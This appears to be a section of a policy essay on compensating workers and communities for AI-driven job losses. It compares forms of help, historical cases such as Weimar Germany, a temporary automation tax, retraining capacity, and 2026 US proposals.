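Much of the disagreement about compensation comes from treating it as one thing. Each form of help replaces some losses and leaves others untouched.

| Form of help | Loss it replaces | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | Earnings, while a person has no job | People still in work; many self-employed people; graduates who never found a first job |
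| Wage insurance | Part of the drop in pay when a person takes a worse job | People without a job; people who have lost standing but not pay |
| Debt relief | Debts that have outgrown income | Renters and people without debts |
| Public services | Clinics, schools or transport that a place has lost | Households that cannot meet their own bills |
| Investment in new local jobs | Employers, and perhaps a town's pride | People who cannot do the new jobs or wait for them |
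| A settlement before the loss | Whatever the parties agree on, plus a say in the change | People with no union or other group to negotiate for them |

Weimar Germany had such a mismatch. More generous unemployment insurance would hardly have helped the shopkeepers and indebted farmers who turned to the Nazis.

Wage insurance would suit many people whom AI pushes into lower-paid work. If a claims handler earning €3,000 a month loses her job and finds another at €2,200, her unemployment benefit stops when she starts the new job. Insurance that covered half the difference would pay her €400 a month. The studies of Milan, Spain and the EU grants did not test wage insurance, so the case for it rests on how closely it matches the loss these workers suffer.

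The same is true of debt relief, though Hungary's experience hints that a moderate party might have kept some of the votes of people with Swiss franc loans if it had made them a credible offer of relief before Jobbik did.

Foster and Frieden favor cash benefits over training and childcare as protection against populism after long-term job loss. Cash reaches people who have lost income immediately, whereas training may be of little use to a 58-year-old. Surveys they cite show that populist voters want more spending on benefits and pensions, and are the least enthusiastic about education and childcare. Cash benefits have become less generous in the EU. After 18 months without work, a single person who had earned the average wage received about 43 percent of it in 2001, but only 31 percent in 2018.

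In American and Indian surveys, however, people in coal regions tended to prefer spending that helped the whole community to payments for the workers who lost their jobs. Other research suggests that a check is more likely than a park or a clinic to seem like a bribe. The preference makes sense where a mine supported a whole town, since closing the mine also hurts the baker and the bus driver, who get no redundancy pay.

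It is much less clear whether stigma changes votes. Populist right parties often call for higher pensions and unemployment benefits but lower spending on programs for the poor, which they portray as serving immigrants. A benefit that only the poorest can claim may therefore be easier to attack than one that everybody pays into. But none of these studies compares the same payment with and without stigma.

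To reduce the backlash, help probably has to be visible to the people who receive it, as the contrast between the EU grants and unemployment benefits suggests. But it may not have to arrive before the vote. When people voted in Milan and Spain, most of the money was still a promise. They could believe it because Milan had already opened its scheme and the Spanish unions had signed the agreement.

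Both governments also knew whom to compensate. Milan could look up the banned cars by fuel and emission standard, and Spain had a list of mines. Each government had imposed the loss itself, so voters could reasonably think it owed them something. When a company uses AI instead of replacing an employee who has retired, no government can identify the person the company would have hired.

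## Pacing AI-driven losses and choosing what to protect first

Governments can slow AI-driven losses, cushion them, or both, but Weimar is only a partial guide to these choices. Germany's output fell by about a quarter between 1928 and 1932, which left less for everyone. AI may raise output while it puts people out of work, so governments could have more money to compensate them. Weimar was also a young democracy where Nazi and Communist paramilitaries fought in the streets, and by 1931 hardly anyone would lend it money, a position few rich countries are in today.

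Growth could also make a loss harder to accept. A shopkeeper in 1932 could see that most of his neighbors were doing badly too, whereas a translator might lose half her income while other people's pay and share prices rise. The German election results can't show how voters would react to that.

### How AI could cause each loss

| Loss | How AI could cause it | Closest Weimar example |
|---|---|---|
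| Income | Dismissals, lower pay and entry-level jobs that never open | Lost export jobs; shopkeepers' and farmers' lower earnings |
| Debts that outgrow income | Lower pay for people whose mortgages depend on white-collar salaries | Farm mortgages |
| Public support | Less revenue from taxes on wages, followed by spending cuts | Brüning's decrees |
| Savings and credit | A fall in AI shares or defaults on AI-related loans | The failure of Danatbank |
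| Standing | Software that makes a profession less valued | None that researchers have measured well |

A couple who each earn $6,000 a month and pay $3,600 on their mortgage spend 30 percent of their income on it. If one of them loses an office job to AI and finds another at half the pay, that share rises to 40 percent. American homeowners were behind on 4.42 percent of mortgages at the end of September 2026, up from 3.99 percent a year earlier, according to McBride (2026), in *MBA*. The increase probably has little to do with AI so far, because unemployment was only 4.1 percent in October and the highest foreclosure rates were among government-backed loans, many of which go to first-time buyers with small deposits.

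A government can lose revenue even while the economy grows. In a hypothetical country, wages total 60 billion euros and profits 40 billion. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent, raising 24 billion. AI then increases total income by 5 percent, but wages fall to 54 billion while profits rise to 51 billion. Revenue falls to 23.85 billion while more people claim benefits. To balance the budget, the government would have to cut spending or tax something else.

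The financial risk is already visible. In November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that the largest technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, about 8 percent of all bonds from financially strong companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank also warned that share prices still looked high on some measures after recent falls and depended heavily on AI profits (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*, 2026). The loans behind AI are complex, opaque and often circular, so trouble in one place could easily spread.

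Mass layoffs are most likely if AI works well, and a crash is most likely if its profits disappoint. Both could happen if AI worked well but competition pushed its price so low that its makers earned little. Of the possibilities in the table, a crash would most resemble 1931, because lenders would pull back and output could fall.

### The case for a temporary tax

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) study how governments should respond when machines or imports take over part of the work in an economy. In their model, people in an automated job can't earn more than the machine costs. If software can do an hour of clerical work for €16, clerks who used to earn €20 must accept €16 or leave. A 10 percent tax on the software would let them earn €17.60 while they look for other work.

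From American wage data, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent of workers in automated routine jobs moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, ignoring retirements, half of them would still be in those jobs after about 25 years.

For a single occupation, and leaving out the effect on everyone else's pay, their formula for the best tax in year $t$ is

$$\tau_t = \frac{\ell_t\, w_t}{m_t}\left(\frac{\chi_t}{\bar{\chi}_t} - 1\right)\epsilon_t$$

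Here $\ell_t$ is the number of workers still in the occupation, $w_t$ is their pay and $m_t$ is what firms spend on the machines. $\chi_t$ is the value to society of giving one of these workers an extra euro, and $\bar{\chi}_t$ is the average of this value across everyone in society. $\epsilon_t$ is the percentage by which the workers' pay falls when firms use 1 percent more machines.

Suppose clerks earn €40 billion in total and firms spend €20 billion on software that replaces them. An extra euro is worth 20 percent more to a clerk than to the average person, and 1 percent more software lowers clerks' pay by 0.2 percent. The best tax on the software is then 40/20 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 percent. Years later, when most clerks have left, those remaining might earn €10 billion in total while firms spend €40 billion on the software. If nothing else has changed, the best tax is only 1 percent, because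 few people would still benefit from it.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the full formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from 1986 onward. They calculated that the best tax would have started at 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well workers could borrow and share risks, and then declined. Without a tax, automation made the affected workers 1 to 3 percent worse off and everyone else about 8 percent better off. The tax would have made the affected workers 2 to 4 percentage points better off and reduced the others' gain by 1 or 2 points.

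If workers can save, the best policy in the model is to hold automation back completely for the first four or five years. This has the same effect as announcing the change in advance, since people can save money and look for other work before their pay falls.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, slowing invention itself lowers welfare. Halving the speed at which the technology improved reduced overall welfare by 0.42 percent. Unlike a tax on using machines, slower invention raises no money for the government to hand out. It also delays technology that people could otherwise use and the government could tax.

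### How large a tax

Economists who favor slowing automation give different reasons. Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too fast even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality. Firms don't take into account that displaced workers earn little while they change occupations and often can't borrow against their future pay. In their model, the best policy raises welfare by 4 percent, and slowing automation remains valuable even with generous social insurance.

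According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning found that the best tax was only 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They were concerned with lasting inequality between richer and poorer workers, not with giving people time to adjust. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, they add that the best tax may become smaller as automation spreads and inequality grows. Their low figure is therefore a weak argument against a higher tax that lasts only a few years.

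*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another reason for a tax. Workers who lose their jobs buy less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Suppose automating a job costs ten similar firms €10,000 in sales between them. The firm that automates loses only €1,000 of this, so a tax of €9,000 would make it take the other firms' losses into account. The tax discourages automation equally well whoever gets the revenue, so the government could give the money to displaced workers, although generous payments might weaken their incentive to retrain.

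*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual work. Many professionals might also feel a loss of standing at that point, and a tax on AI would delay that loss without repairing it.

All these models measure how well off people are, not how they vote. They support a slower transition on economic grounds, but the political benefit is a guess.

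### When retraining cannot keep up

Faster adoption of AI can do more damage even if AI eventually takes over the same amount of work. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) simulates an economy in which machines end up doing 35 percent of the work that people used to do. If adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good, compared with 26 percent if it takes 4.4 years.

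The difference arises mainly because trainers, courses and advisers are limited. The number of people who complete retraining and find work in a year is

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-1.26\,U/Z}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of people waiting or training and $Z$ is the most the system can handle in a year. If $Z$ is 100,000 and 100,000 people are in the queue, they complete retraining at a rate of 72,000 a year. With 300,000 in the queue, the rate is only 98,000 a year. As the wait gets longer, more people give up and retire or claim disability benefits. Those who do finish arrive in new occupations at the same time as many others, which lowers pay there.

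The faster version would be worthwhile only if AI eventually raised labor productivity by at least 7.2 percent, or 12 percent if the free time of people who stop working is given no value. Levy Yeyati considers possible gains of 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the largest exceeds 7.2 percent, and none reaches 12 percent. If the retraining system could handle twice as many people, the required gain would drop from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, so a gain of 4.1 percent would be enough. Expanding retraining before the losses arrive could therefore replace some of the slowing.

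Nobody knows how many people the American system could handle. The standard case assumes about 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, or roughly 4.5 million Americans. The main federal program trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year, though most people change jobs without it. The results also depend on the final share of work that AI takes over. If that share is 25 percent instead of 35, the faster version needs a productivity gain of only 3.8 percent.

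People who give up on work may stop voting rather than turn to radical parties. Kurer found that those who dropped out of routine jobs tended to do this, so rapid automation could do serious harm that barely appears in election results.

### Objections to slowing down

The most obvious drawback of a slower pace is lost output. People who would have gained from cheaper services, many of them poor, wait longer for them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) rejects the hope that slower AI progress will protect workers, and argues that they could gain even from very extensive automation.

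Other countries might not slow down. If Germany taxed translation software and Poland didn't, German publishers could send their texts to Poland, and German translators would lose the work anyway. The tax would have to cover imported services too, which is hard to enforce when files are so easy to send abroad. It would work better for jobs such as hospital administration, which employers can't easily move to another country. A country could also tax the use of AI within its borders without stopping its companies from developing AI for export.

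A slower transition would also shift some of the harm from current employees to young people looking for a first job. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that AI would let it reduce its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. If 4 percent of its employees left by choice each year, Block could have reached 6,000 without dismissals, but only by hiring no one for more than twelve years.

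Lehr and Restrepo leave this drawback out of their model because they assume that new workers start in unaffected jobs. That was reasonable when machines replaced typists and assemblers while other office work was growing. It is much less reasonable if AI affects most of the jobs that graduates would otherwise enter. A tax that protects existing workers would then need to come with support for hiring beginners.

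Steady progress in AI may also produce sudden losses. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows that when some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can abruptly wipe out the human firms. A small tax might delay their collapse without spreading out the loss.

A government may also fail to keep to a slow schedule. In 1990, Colombia planned to open its economy to trade gradually, but it rushed the change through in two years, partly because it feared that political opposition would later stop the reform. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years later. Companies would press for a temporary AI tax to end early, while the workers it protects would want to keep it forever.

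### Which measures should come first

The table rates the evidence that each measure would limit radicalization. "Supported" means that studies of voting in other crises suggest it would. "Extrapolated" means that the evidence comes from a related loss or policy, and "untested" means that the only support comes from economic models or reasoning.

| Measure | Main loss it addresses | Evidence from votes |
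|---|---|---|
| Avoid spending cuts while displacement is rising | Public support | Supported |
| Enact help before the losses arrive | Income | Extrapolated from Milan's car ban and Spain's mines |
| Offer debt relief before retraining | Debts that outgrow income | Extrapolated from Hungary's loans and Weimar's farms |
| Extend benefits automatically when unemployment rises | Income | Untested |
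| Expand retraining in advance | Income | Untested |
| Tax automation temporarily | Income and the pace of its loss | Untested |

Avoiding spending cuts has the strongest support, since researchers found that cuts helped extremist or radical parties in Weimar, in Britain and across European regions. It also doesn't require a new agency or a way to identify who lost work to AI. However, a government can't borrow forever if wages stay low, so it would eventually need to raise more from profits or capital. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that lower taxes on labor could raise employment, as could an automation tax combined with lower taxes on capital. But lower taxes on labor would make the revenue problem worse at first.

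Debt relief should come before retraining because a mortgage payment falls due every month. Levy Yeyati's figures imply that retraining and finding a job take more than nine months on average, even without a queue. A lender could let a displaced worker postpone payments for a year and add them to the end of the loan, which would be much cheaper than canceling the debt. But postponement would help only people whose income recovers. Someone in a profession where pay has permanently halved would need a smaller debt or a cheaper home.

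Automatic triggers save time, because parliament doesn't have to pass a new law in the middle of a crisis, and they make help more predictable. Choosing what sets them off is difficult. Unemployment figures miss many of the people AI would hurt. A trigger based on entry-level hiring or pay in exposed occupations would react sooner, but it would also produce more false alarms.

Some evidence supports longer unemployment benefits, but it concerns work rather than voting. Levy Yeyati cites American research on people who had been unemployed for at least half a year. About 9.3 percent of them left the labor force each month, and ten more weeks of potential benefits reduced that share by about half a percentage point.

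### What the 2026 proposals would protect

American proposals for responding to AI job losses focus on income. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits and extend them to more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

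The bill would put help into law in advance and trigger it automatically, and its wider coverage addresses a gap. But with unemployment at 4.1 percent, about 7.5 million more Americans would have to be out of work before the 52-week limit applied. A shortage of graduate jobs could last for years without raising unemployment nearly that much.

Several research groups want to strengthen the same system. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would support people who lose a job for any reason, so nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible. This is a sensible lesson from the American program for workers displaced by trade, which had to certify the cause of each job loss. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that the program's payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings workers lost to imports.

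In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) points out that unemployment insurance would still not be enough in a sweeping displacement. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* works out the cost of a separate insurance scheme for workers whom AI disrupts. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI's pace does not justify waiting. This argument is most convincing for measures that would be useful anyway, such as better unemployment insurance. It is weaker for a tax on AI, which could cost a lot if the job losses never came.

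In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Workers would get income and more influence over how employers use technology, which might also protect some of their standing. Spain's deal with its mining unions gives the proposal some support, but it is weak evidence for redesigning a national system.

AI companies have mainly backed training, for example through RAISE US. Its $500 million comes to about $330 for each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, and training doesn't help people make next month's mortgage payment.

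These proposals would do much more for a dismissed employee than for a self-employed translator with a large mortgage or a town whose clinic closes when tax revenue falls. Mortgage lenders and governments could agree now on when homeowners may postpone payments. Governments could also commit to maintaining spending on benefits and local services if AI reduces revenue from taxes on wages, and decide in advance which other taxes would eventually replace that revenue.
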